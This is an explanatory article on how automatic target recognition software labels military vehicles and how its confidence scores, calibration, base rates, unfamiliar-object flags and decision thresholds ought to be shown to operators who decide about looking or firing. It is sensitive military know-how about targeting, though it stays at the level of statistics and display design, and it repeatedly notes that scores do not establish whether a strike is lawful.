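# Showing Automatic Target Recognition Results to Military Operators

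## What a target recognition system produces and who uses it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects objects in data from radar, sonar, and infrared or ordinary cameras, and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or launcher. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) traces the radar branch of the field to 1978, when the first satellite with an imaging radar was launched. Armed forces want the software because their sensors collect more than people can look at. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial pictures for the US military, projects in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the data could triple within five to ten years.

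Aided target recognition (AiTR) is ATR in which the software marks or labels objects and a person makes the decision. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook on ATR, counts most ATR systems as AiTR in this broad sense. By contrast, a missile seeker that selects its own aim point in the last seconds of flight acts without anyone reading its output first. In AiTR, the first person to read the output is the operator, who may be an image analyst, a sensor operator on an aircraft, a gunner or an infantry soldier.

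### From sensor data to a label

Suppose an aircraft with an infrared camera flies past a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, standing at the edge of a wood. The raw video is shaky and contains noise and dead pixels, so software first cleans and steadies the frames. *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology* (Ratches, 2011) lists this step as preprocessing.

Detection comes next, usually in two passes. A fast prescreener searches the whole frame and keeps the patches that stand out. These include the tank's warm engine deck, but also some hot ground and a gap between two trees, both of which engineers call clutter. A slower second pass examines each patch and discards most of the clutter. For radar images, Zhou and colleagues trace this arrangement to a system that Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, proposed in 1993.

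The software then classifies what is left, often from coarse to fine, first as a vehicle, then as a tank, then as a T-72, and perhaps as a particular version of the T-72. Engineers call the levels detection, classification, recognition and identification, and some add fingerprinting, which means picking out one individual vehicle. Each programme defines these words for itself. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes a US programme on telling friend from foe in which a person on foot counted as "identified" once the software had determined that they were carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, the same word could mean that the software had found the person's name. How specific the label has to be depends on the job. According to Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, "tank" or "truck" is often enough for intelligence analysis, but targeting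 requires telling a T-72 from a T-90, a later Russian tank.

Tracking links detections from frame to frame, so the tank keeps one number as it moves. Its label can change. If the tank pulls out from under the branches, the camera records more of the hull and the software recomputes its scores.

Some sensors produce images that an operator can't easily check. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud, but a vehicle in a SAR image appears as a cluster of bright reflections that bears little resemblance to a photograph. Speckle and geometric distortion make the image even harder to read. An operator who doubts the label on an infrared image can look at the vehicle's outline, but may need a trained analyst or a second sensor to check a label on a SAR image.

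### What the report contains

The software produces a report on each object. The report for the tank at the edge of the wood might contain the illustrative values below.

| Field | Illustrative value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores | Tank 0.80; armoured personnel carrier 0.13; truck 0.05; other 0.02 | One score for each class, adding up to 1 |
| Type scores | T-72 0.48; T-90 0.27; other tank 0.05 | The tank score of 0.80, divided among types |
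| Position | Latitude and longitude, with a 90% error of 20 m | Nine computed positions in ten lie within 20 m of the object |
| Time | 14:32:07 | When the camera took the frame, which may be well before the label reaches a screen |
| Track | Number 117, held for 6 seconds | The same object across successive frames |
| Sensor | Infrared camera, 4 km away | Where the evidence came from |
| Image quality | Fair; 30 pixels across the object, lower hull behind branches | How much the software had to work with |

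Real formats hold much the same information. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists fields for a standard military video report, including the object's location and class, a track number, start and end times, and a confidence level. The position error follows a US Army convention, which *Target Location Error 90* (Wood, 2016) describes as the three-dimensional region around the true location that contains 90% of the positions the sensor computes.

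In the example, the software gives "tank" a score of 0.80 but "T-72" only 0.48. If the screen shows only "T-72", the operator sees a label that is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, according to the software's own scores. This can easily happen because many systems pass on only the highest score and its label, and a narrow data link may not carry the whole report. In *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*, Richards argues that analysts need to know how certain a declared identity is compared with its alternatives, and calls providing this an "often-neglected" function of ATR systems.

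Confidence is the number that the software attaches to its label. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a confidence of 0.80 in the label "tank" can be read as an 80% chance of a tank only if the scores cover every possibility at that level of classification. The scores are also often calculated on the assumption that all classes were equally likely beforehand and that the training images resemble what the camera is recording now. Confidence is a probability only after calibration, which adjusts it to match the share of labels that prove correct.

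The table has no field for the tank's allegiance. The textbook chapter uses the T-72 as its example of an ambiguous case, since an enemy T-72 and a NATO T-72 have the same shape. Allegiance has to come from other information, such as the reported positions of friendly units. A high score for "T-72" also doesn't show whether the tank is a lawful target, since an enemy tank may be burnt out or its crew may be surrendering. Testers face the same problem when a military truck is a target and the software reports the civilian version of the same truck. They have to agree beforehand whether to count that as a correct detection or a false alarm.

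### Four users and the time they have

Image analysts work at desks on pictures from satellites and drones, and they usually have the most time. Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that many of them still scan imagery and mark changes by hand, and that they are personally accountable for judgments that may lead to military action. They have little doctrine on how to handle a confidence score, so their organisations fall back on manual review. Pierson regards this as a failure to adopt a mature technology and wants software to make the first pass by default. Pierson also concedes that the caution is a form of risk management, which seems right as long as analysts haven't been told what a score of 0.80 allows them to do. Analysts' time is also shrinking. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, on an exercise in which one targeting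 cell cut the time between sensing and engagement from hours to minutes.

On a helicopter, the sensor operator watches live video with the software's marks drawn over it. A helicopter flying at 70 metres a second towards a vehicle 4 kilometres away reaches it in just under a minute, which limits how long the crew can study it. The operator and the software may also receive different video. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software receives 120 finely graded frames a second while the operator watches 30 coarser ones. A box around what looks like empty ground may therefore be a false alarm or mark a faint object that the operator's screen cannot show. At sea, Naval News' *MARTAC USVs Gain Real-Time Machine Vision from SEA.AI* (2026) describes uncrewed boats with software that classifies contacts at the sensor, so nobody has to watch the video.

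Soldiers in contact with an enemy have seconds to decide, because the vehicle they are looking at may be aiming at them. Breaking Defense (2019) described the US Army's plan for ATLAS, an aid for gunners in armoured vehicles. The software lists "objects of interest", the gunner chooses one, and the gun turns towards it. The gunner then looks through the gun's sight, the most detailed sensor available, before making the final decision. Other designs mark objects directly on the soldier's view of the ground. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) examines such designs in head-mounted and in-vehicle displays. The mark, whether a box or a glow, is a cue that draws the eye to an object.

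Commanders may never see the image, only a symbol on the common operational picture, the shared map of friendly, hostile and unknown forces. The symbol can show very little of the report. According to Whitworth, Breaking Defense reported, Army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. That is one every 3.6 seconds, so twenty people sharing the work equally would each have 72 seconds per decision, including any time spent finding out what the symbol was based on.

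### Counting right and wrong answers

A hit is a target that a person or system reports, a miss is a target that goes unreported, and a false alarm is a non-target reported as a target. The hit rate is the share of targets reported, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets reported as targets.

The second rate is hard to measure outside a laboratory because nobody can say how many non-targets a landscape contains. Engineers often count false alarms per square kilometre, per video frame or per hour instead. These figures depend heavily on the counting rule. One rock in a video can count as 30 false alarms a second, or as one in total if the testers merge repeats. Very low rates are also hard to verify. *Definitions and Performance Measures* estimates that to confirm a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to establish the true contents of an area nearly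 the size of Connecticut.

When there are several classes, a confusion matrix shows which ones the software mixes up. In the matrix below, each row is a true class and each column is the class the software reported. The numbers are again illustrative.

| True class | Reported as tank | Reported as truck | Reported as personnel carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank (100) | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Truck (100) | 4 | 90 | 6 |
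| Personnel carrier (100) | 20 | 5 | 75 |

The software labelled 245 of the 300 vehicles correctly, or 82%. An operator sees the report but does not know what each vehicle really is, so they need to know how often a reported label is right. Of the 104 vehicles reported as tanks, 80 were tanks, or 77%. That share would change with the base rate, the proportion of real tanks in the scene. This matrix contains only vehicles, and a system that searches open country needs another row and column for things that are not targets.

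Most detectors give each object a strength and report those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. Software that cannot tell targets from clutter produces a straight diagonal, and better software produces a curve that bows towards the upper left corner, where the hit rate is high and the false-alarm rate is low. A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because software that reported a target at every pixel would score 100%. The curve describes performance on one set of test data, and a threshold that gave a 5% false-alarm rate on that data may give a different rate in the field.

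People have a threshold too, although nobody can read it off a dial. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, estimates it from the two rates. It separates sensitivity, or how well a person tells targets from non-targets, from bias, or how readily the person says "target":

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.90) is about 1.28. A higher d' means better discrimination. A c of zero means no bias, and a negative c means a bias toward saying "target". The formulas assume that targets and non-targets produce normal curves of equal width, which real data only approximate.

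Take an operator who, working alone, reports 90% of targets and raises false alarms on 10% of non-targets. With a recognition aid the figures become 95% and 20%. The aid seems to have helped, since misses have halved. The calculation is less flattering:

- Without the aid, d' = 1.282 − (−1.282) = 2.56, and c = 0.
- With the aid, d' = 1.645 − (−0.842) = 2.49, and c = −0.40.

Sensitivity has fallen slightly, but by too little to detect in a test with a hundred objects of each kind. The aid changed the operator's bias, making them readier to say "target" but no better at telling targets from other objects. An operator with the original d' of 2.56 who accepted 20% false alarms would have found about 96% of the targets without the aid. A crew searching for mines would probably accept the extra false alarms in return for finding more targets, but a gunner beside a road full of farm traffic should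 not.

### What is in service, and how well it works

The largest known user of this technology is the US military, through Maven. The Pentagon began the project in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and NGA took over its imagery work in January 2023. NGA Maven had 20,000 active users in the spring of 2025, according to Breaking Defense, and more than 30,000 by March 2026, according to congressional testimony by NGA's deputy director (Markham, 2026). The Maven Smart System, the battlefield-management software that shares the name, has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data systems, according to an official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

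Infantry squads were further behind. In a 2025 Army exercise in California, a small drone took off on its own, searched an area and sent its detections to the map on soldiers' handheld devices. The soldiers liked it, but the programme's lead said that aided target recognition had "not yet been fielded" (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*).

There is much less public evidence on accuracy than on adoption. Markham testified that military commands reported NGA Maven had cut the time needed to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases, but this measures speed, not how many labels were right. NGA lists models that "meet or exceed" human performance in detection, classification and tracking among Maven's achievements, but does not give the test conditions.

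Open research shows how much those conditions matter. For more than 25 years, the main test for radar ATR has been MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern image-recognition network on MSTAR, and it got 99.1% of the labels right. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, and retrained the network. It still got 73.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. The network could classify most images from the narrow frame of ground around the vehicle because the training and test images shared the same surroundings.

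A newer collection, *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), has more varied scenes, with some vehicles off-centre or partly hidden. On its 40 types of civilian vehicle, Shaya's network scored 96.8% in the two simple scenes where it had trained and 22.8% in cluttered scenes new to it. Blanking out the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the radar's downward viewing angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in training, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

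These results are for civilian vehicles and a modest training set, and a military programme with a larger image library may do considerably better. But libraries have gaps, and Shaya tested their effect too. When no vehicle type had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network got 22.4% right. When most types had images at the test angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%. The network assigned most of their images to types it had in its library, so an operator would have seen the name of a familiar but incorrect vehicle.

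## Turning machine scores into probabilities that hold in the field

With most recognition software, "T-72, 0.90" does not mean a 90% chance that the vehicle is a T-72, though an operator will naturally read it that way. Even on the developer's own test images, the share of correct labels among those scored 0.90 may not be 90%. Where the score does match that share, it can stop matching in a landscape with fewer targets, at a new viewing angle, or when the sensor picks up a vehicle missing from the library.

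In 2003, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories argued in *An informative confidence metric for ATR* that an image analyst needs a reliability estimate with every declaration the software makes. They wrote that this need had "generally been overlooked or ignored" while the field concentrated on detection and identification. Their metric covered the declared target and its competing hypotheses. When they applied it, they found that seemingly similar radar systems differed fundamentally in whether they could identify a target with high confidence.

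### From raw scores to calibrated confidence

The last layer of a neural network produces one raw score for each class, and a raw score can be any number. A function called softmax converts the raw scores z into values between 0 and 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), with the sum running over all classes j

Suppose the tank at the edge of the wood gets raw scores of 3.69 for tank, 1.87 for armoured personnel carrier, 0.92 for truck and 0 for anything else. Their exponentials are about 40, 6.5, 2.5 and 1, which add up to 50. Dividing each by 50 gives the probabilities of 0.80, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.02 in the example report.

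These values look like probabilities because softmax makes any four numbers add up to 1, but no step in the calculation compares 0.80 with how often the network is right. Training also tends to push the top score too high, because the usual training rule keeps raising the correct class's score even after the network labels every training image correctly.

Engineers check how well scores match accuracy by running the network on labelled images it did not train on. They group the network's labels by confidence and calculate the share that are correct in each group. A reliability diagram plots that share against the group's average confidence. A perfectly calibrated network produces points on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The table gives illustrative figures for 1,000 labels.

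| Stated confidence | Number of labels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of labels in each group:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |share correct_m − average confidence_m|

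Here n_m is the number of labels in group m and n is the total. For the table, ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.7 × 0.06, or 0.071. On average, the stated confidence differs from the observed accuracy by about seven percentage points.

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide every raw score by one number, the temperature T, before applying softmax. They choose the T that gives the highest overall probability to the true classes of a set of held-out images. With T = 2, the tank's softmax score falls from 0.80 to 0.55, and the other three rise to 0.22, 0.14 and 0.09. Temperature scaling changes the scores but not the order of the classes, so it cannot correct a wrong label.

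Temperature scaling has had mixed results on radar images. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tested it on three networks using the MSTAR radar images. It roughly doubled the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best-calibrated network, from 0.011 to 0.021. It lowered another network's ECE slightly, from 0.183 to 0.169, and left the third's unchanged at 0.034.

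The best network's calibration got worse because the network had labelled every held-out image correctly. With no errors in that set, raising the confidence always improved the fit, so the fitted temperature was only 0.03. That temperature multiplies every raw score by more than 30 and pushes nearly all confidences to 1, but 2% of the labels on the test images were wrong.

The worst network's accuracy on the test images fell from 93% to 76% in the last round of training, while its accuracy on the training and held-out images stayed almost perfect, so a developer who had only those two sets would have had no warning. Lee and Kim then fitted a second statistical model that used the network's internal features as well as its scores to predict the gap between confidence and correctness. This cut the worst network's ECE to 0.085, a real gain, but its confidence was still off by an average of more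 than eight percentage points.

A network with a low ECE can also be badly wrong in one range of confidence. The best of the three networks had an ECE of 0.011, but in one range its scores were off by 66 points. Few images fell in that range, so they hardly affected the average, but the good average doesn't help an operator who sees one of them. Errors can also cancel within a range, for example if the network is overconfident about tanks and underconfident about trucks.

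Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, add another complication because developers can ask them for confidence in different ways. *Spatial-Semantic Uncertainty in VLM-Based Target Search* (2026) compared six ways of questioning GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 500 target images. Accuracy stayed between 89% and 93%, but the quality of the confidence values varied much more. Asking directly for a score gave the fewest confident mistakes, while asking directly for a probability gave the lowest ECE, 0.047. Rewording a question can therefore undo a calibration, so developers need to repeat the test after each rewording.

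### Rare targets and false reports

Calibration on a test set holds for the mix of objects in that set. Suppose developers test a detector on equal numbers of missile launchers and other objects, and a unit then uses it to search a region with 50 launchers among 10,000 objects. The detector reports 90% of the launchers and raises false alarms on 1% of the other objects.

- 50 launchers × 0.90 = 45 true reports
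- 9,950 other objects × 0.01 = 99.5, or about 100 false reports
- 45 / (45 + 99.5) = 31% of reports are right

When there are 199 other objects for every launcher, a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate is wrong in more than two out of three of its reports, even though it works exactly as it did in testing.

Bayes' rule gives the correction for a single score. It is easiest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

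odds in the field = odds from the test score × (target odds in the field / target odds in the test set)

A calibrated score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1. The odds of a target were 1 to 1 in the half-and-half test set and are 50 to 9,950 in the field. The corrected odds are therefore 9 × 50/9,950 = 0.045, or a probability of about 4%.

That is much lower than 31% because the 31% covers all reports together, including those with scores very close to 1. A report, whatever its score, is 90 times as likely for a launcher as for another object (90% against 1%), but a score of exactly 0.90 is only 9 times as likely. The next table shows how high a score must be to mean much when targets are rare.

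| Score, calibrated on a half-and-half test set | Chance of a launcher if 10% of objects are launchers | Chance if 0.5% are launchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 33% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 83% |

Few test sets contain enough images to show whether a score of 0.999 is wrong once or five times in a thousand. Five errors instead of one would lower the 83% in the right-hand column to about 50%.

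When there are several classes, the same correction multiplies each class's score by that class's base rate in the field, divides the result by the class's base rate in the test set, and rescales the corrected scores to add up to 1.

Public test sets can differ greatly from field conditions because nearly every frame contains a target. Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation*, tested drone detectors on 318 paired infrared and colour videos. In the test videos, frames with a drone outnumbered frames without one by 73 to 1. Their combined detector reported a drone in 95% of the frames that contained one, and 99.6% of its drone reports were correct. But it also reported a drone in 31% of the empty frames. If those two rates held at a site where one frame in a hundred contained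 a drone, only about 3% of its drone reports would be correct.

### Who sets the base rate

The correction requires an estimate of how many launchers are in the region, which the image does not contain. That estimate may be poor. If intelligence staff can only say that there are between 10 and 200 launchers among the 10,000 objects, a score of 0.90 means the probability that an object is a launcher is anywhere from 1% to 16%. This range is still useful because even its upper end is far below 90%.

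The base rate also depends on where the sensor points and on what the software has already removed. A known launcher depot has a higher rate than open farmland. A stricter prescreener raises the rate by removing clutter, but the clutter that remains looks more like launchers. Developers therefore have to recalibrate the scores on the detections that pass the prescreener.

Operators already make this kind of correction in their heads. George, Banerjee and Moore (2018), in *Context Exploitation using Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, describe a sensor that reports Russian bombers with 80% confidence, once over Kyiv and once over New York. The operator could accept both figures unchanged, or reject the surprising report, which defeats the purpose of having the sensor. They prefer a third option, where the operator corrects the figures to something like 90% for Kyiv and 0.01% for New York, and they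 look for a principled way to do this.

Those corrections imply specific assumptions. Going from 80% to 90% raises the odds from 4:1 to 9:1. If half the examples in the test set behind the 80% contained bombers, the operator has assumed that bombers over Kyiv are 2.25 times as likely as no bombers. Going from 80% to 0.01% divides the odds by about 40,000. An operator who is comfortable with both corrected figures may still be surprised by how strong an assumption the second one requires.

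Now suppose the software makes the correction and the operator doesn't know it. The screen shows 90% for Kyiv, and the operator, again reasoning that bombers are likely there, raises it to 95%. The error is far worse over New York, where the screen shows 0.01% and a second correction of the same size lowers that to about 1 in 400 million. Hardly any sensor reading could then persuade the operator that a surprise attack was happening, although the sensor is there to detect one. To avoid counting context twice, designers have to decide whether the software or the operator applies it. If the software does, the operator needs to know which base rate it used.

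George and colleagues built software that learns context from which objects usually appear together. In one invented case, the sensor cannot distinguish between three warhead types, so each gets a probability of 33%. The software raises one type to 67% if the launch came from a country that often fires it alongside a warhead already identified, and lowers it to 16% for a country that rarely uses it. In a test with everyday photographs, they supposed that a blurred object beside a dog was equally likely to be another dog, a cat or a pair of skis. The software gave skis a probability of 0.65% if the picture came from an animal collection and 64% if it came from a sports collection.

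When the evidence is this weak, the person who chooses the context largely determines the answer. The software limits this problem by giving context little weight when the sensor reports high certainty. This safeguard works only if the sensor's certainty is calibrated, because an overconfident sensor would override correct context.

### When field conditions change

The odds correction assumes that launchers and clutter look the same in the field as in testing, and that only their numbers differ. Zhou and colleagues list many reasons a target can look different on radar. A vehicle may turn its turret, stand partly behind cover or carry new equipment. The radar may use another frequency or resolution, and an enemy may jam it.

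New terrain alone can make a calibration unreliable. Shaya's network almost never mislabeled images from its two training scenes but mislabeled most images from new scenes, so a temperature fitted on the training scenes would not suit the new ones. Prior training on more radar data did not solve the problem. When Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images, it labeled only 16.8% of images from new scenes correctly. When Shaya removed the vehicles from MSTAR images, SARATR-X still got 79% right, compared with 73% for the first network, so it had learned to use the background even more.

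Infrared detectors have a similar problem. In Suttorp and colleagues' study, the infrared detector had an ECE of 0.021 on the validation videos and 0.082 on the test videos. Combining infrared and colour reduced the test ECE to 0.057. Calibration was worst in the hardest cases of thermal crossover, when a drone is nearly the same temperature as its background and fades from the infrared picture. Every method had an ECE of at least 0.141 in those cases.

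Even the better figures overstate how good the detectors are, because almost every frame contained a drone. A program that ignored the video and reported "drone, 0.986" on every test frame would have had an ECE of about zero, but would have been useless for telling frames with drones from empty ones. Developers therefore need to report both the ECE and how well the scores separate targets from non-targets, and to test on a realistic share of empty frames.

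Cloud has a comparable effect on software that combines optical and radar satellite images. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) plots accuracy minus confidence for several such systems that label the ground pixel by pixel. Under cloud, competing systems were consistently overconfident, while the gap for the paper's own method stayed close to zero. An overall figure for the whole image set would have hidden this by mixing cloudy and clear areas. Separate plots would suit ATR too, with one reliability diagram for each terrain, range band and viewing angle that operators will meet.

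Decoys cause a different kind of failure, which can occur even when the network measures shapes accurately. Suppose 40% of the objects in an area that look like T-72s are inflatable copies that no available sensor can tell from real ones. Then the chance that any given one is a real T-72 is at most 60%, however clear the image. Decoys lower the share of T-72-shaped objects that are real T-72s, and the enemy controls that share and has good reason to keep it secret.

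### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

A middling score can come from a poor view of a familiar object or from an object unlike anything in the training data. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. If branches hide the parts that distinguish a T-72 from a T-90, the uncertainty comes from the sensor data, and a second look from another side may resolve it. If the object is a mobile crane and the training data contains no cranes, the uncertainty comes from the model, so adding cranes to the training data might help but a sharper picture will not.

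Softmax scores do not separate these cases, and an unfamiliar object need not receive a middling score. The scores must add up to 1 over the known classes, so the network divides 100% among tank, truck and personnel carrier even when the object is the crane. *Target Detection on Hyperspectral Images* (2023), which concerns cameras that record many wavelengths, calls it a common misconception that a network's output probability captures all of its uncertainty. In its experiments, additional measures of uncertainty flagged some pixels as unreliable even though their target probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

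One way to detect objects that the training data did not adequately cover is to use a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. *Country-wide Retrieval of Forest Structure From Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery* (2021), which used an ensemble to map forests, reports that ensembles generally give the most reliable uncertainty estimates among comparable methods. Training should make the networks produce similar scores for familiar objects, but their scores may differ for unfamiliar ones. If ten networks all give an object 0.50 for "tank", their agreement suggests that the image is ambiguous. If five give 0.95 and five give 0.05, the average is still 0.50, but the disagreement suggests that the training data was not enough to determine the answer.

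Networks in an ensemble that train on the same images can learn the same shortcut and agree on a wrong answer. Shaya ran every experiment from three random starts, and all three networks relied on the background and lost accuracy on vehicles missing from the library. Shaya did not report whether they chose the same wrong names, so this only suggests that they share errors. Still, agreement among networks trained on the same images is weaker evidence than agreement between two different sensors.

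### Flagging unfamiliar objects

The simplest "none of these" rule rejects any object whose top score is low. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the problem, explains that this rule is unreliable because unknown objects vary enormously and some of them get high scores. An enemy can also design images that get high scores.

A better approach is to train the network to reject confusers, which are objects that the software could mistake for targets. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) did this with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using radar images. They trained networks on ten target types and three confuser types, and held out other confuser types for testing. The training rule spreads a confuser's scores evenly over all classes and makes the network's internal response weak for confusers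 and strong for targets. The software averages the strength of that response over 25 networks and answers "none of these" when the average falls below a threshold.

One way to set the threshold is to choose the point where the share of confusers rejected exceeds the share of targets rejected by the widest margin. This treats accepting a confuser and rejecting a target as equally serious mistakes. If a commander considers one worse than the other, the threshold can be adjusted to reflect that. In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) calibrated the scores of a radar system that may encounter unknown targets. They used the calibrated scores to produce a short list of identities with a chosen error rate instead of a single label.

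Other methods measure how far a new object lies from the training data. Before its last layer, a network describes each object as a list of numbers, z. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) applies this idea to drones identified by their radio signals. For each known type k it computes the Mahalanobis distance:

d_k(z) = √[(z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)]

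Here μ_k is the average description of type k, and Σ_k records how members of that type vary. A difference counts for less if members of the type often differ in that way. The software assigns the drone to the nearest type, unless the distance is more than three standard deviations above the average distance for that type. In that case it rejects the drone as unknown and stores its description, so that a group of similar unknowns can later become a new type.

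If the distances follow a normal curve, the three-standard-deviation rule wrongly rejects about one familiar drone in 700. The share of unknown drones it catches depends on how much they differ from the familiar ones, so the rule guarantees no minimum.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested a distance measure on radar images at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks on simulated images of ten military vehicles with heavy noise added. The software measured the distance from each new image to its nearest neighbour among the training descriptions, and flagged the image if that distance was larger than 99% of the distances within the training data. The ranges below cover four networks the researchers examined closely.

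| Test images | Share flagged as unfamiliar | Share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real radar images from a much steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of household objects | 100% | No correct label exists |
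| Random noise | 100% | No correct label exists |

The method flagged every input that was plainly not a radar image of a vehicle. It was much less useful for predicting when the network would be wrong. For one network, the method flagged 92% of the clean simulated images, but the network had labelled 92% of those flagged images correctly. At the steeper angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues concluded that such a flag cannot replace a measure of accuracy.

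That conclusion is sound for whole image sets, but the flag had some value for individual images too. On the real radar images from similar angles, all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on the rest. The weakest got 52% of flagged images right and 76% of the others, and the strongest got 78% and 92%. A display could reasonably use the flag as a reason to look again, but it should not present the flag as a finding that the label is wrong, since most of the flagged labels in that set were right.

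A flag can also fail by never appearing. The drone detector in Suttorp and colleagues' study was designed to withhold a report when its uncertainty passed a threshold. The lowest threshold they tried was 0.05, but the highest uncertainty on any frame where the detector favoured "drone" was 0.046, so the detector never withheld a report. A developer who tested only on that dataset could not tell whether the safeguard worked.

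For radar, some gaps in the library can be found without analyzing the image. In Shaya's test of a library with 45-degree gaps, the network labeled 89.5% of the images of types missing at the test angle as types that the library covered at that angle. Random guessing would have produced 75% or less. The network had apparently learned to associate the look of that angle with the types it had seen there. It correctly identified 69% of the images of the other types, so a user would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

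The radar's viewing angle and the angles in the library are always on record. Shaya therefore proposes that the software compare them for each candidate type and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This rule needs no new network, but it would not catch an unfamiliar vehicle seen from a familiar angle, so it can only supplement the other methods.

Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version in *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*. A second model is trained on the first model's past errors to predict, from features of the current situation, whether the first model's advice is likely to be right. The researchers plan to test this with people classifying ships as friendly, uncertain or suspect. So far they have published results for 35 participants working without the aid, who labelled about 81% of ships correctly.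 Because it relies on past errors, the second model may also be of little help in an unprecedented situation.

All of these methods start from an object that the detector has already found. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) points out that detectors may ignore unfamiliar objects, and that the standard tests conceal this. These tests examine only the detections that the software produces, so an object it misses does not count against it. A new type of launcher might therefore get no box, score or warning, and its part of the operator's screen would look the same as empty ground.

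## Choosing which objects to flag and what to say about them

Designers need to choose which objects the display marks based on what the operator has to decide. A calibrated probability measures how likely an object is to be a target, but how high it must be to justify acting depends on the action. A 5% chance that an object is a missile launcher may be enough for an analyst to spend ten seconds looking at it, while a 90% chance may be too low to justify firing.

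### Deriving a threshold from the cost of errors

Suppose an object is a target with probability p, and the operator can either act or hold back. Acting on a non-target costs C_false, and holding back from a real target costs C_miss. The right choice costs nothing. On average, the two options cost:

- Acting: (1 − p) × C_false
- Holding back: p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss. Adding p × C_false to both sides gives C_false < p × (C_false + C_miss), so the operator should act if

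p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. The figures below are invented, and the units differ between the rows.

| Decision | C_false | C_miss | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a second look | 1 (a few wasted seconds) | 49 (a launcher goes unnoticed) | 2% |
| Use force | 49 (a strike on the wrong vehicle) | 1 (a launcher survives for now) | 98% |

An operator may have to make both decisions about the same object. Suppose the software gives an object a 5% chance of being a launcher. The expected loss is 2.45 from ignoring it and 0.95 from looking, so the operator looks. The closer view raises the probability to 90%. The expected loss is now 4.9 from using force and 0.9 from waiting, so the operator should not fire. Moving from 5% to 90% took evidence 171 times as likely to come from a launcher as from anything else. Reaching 98% would take additional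 evidence about five times as likely to come from a launcher as from anything else.

A display with a single "target" threshold cannot serve both the decision to look again and the decision to fire. If designers set the threshold at 2%, the weakest objects labelled "target" are something else 98% of the time, which is dangerous if a gunner takes the label as grounds to fire. If they set it at 98%, an object with a 5% chance of being a target never appears, so nobody takes a second look at it.

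The rule works only if p is calibrated and already reflects the base rate, and even then it does not determine whether a strike is lawful. It is also applied to each object separately, although an operator who looks at one object has less time for the next.

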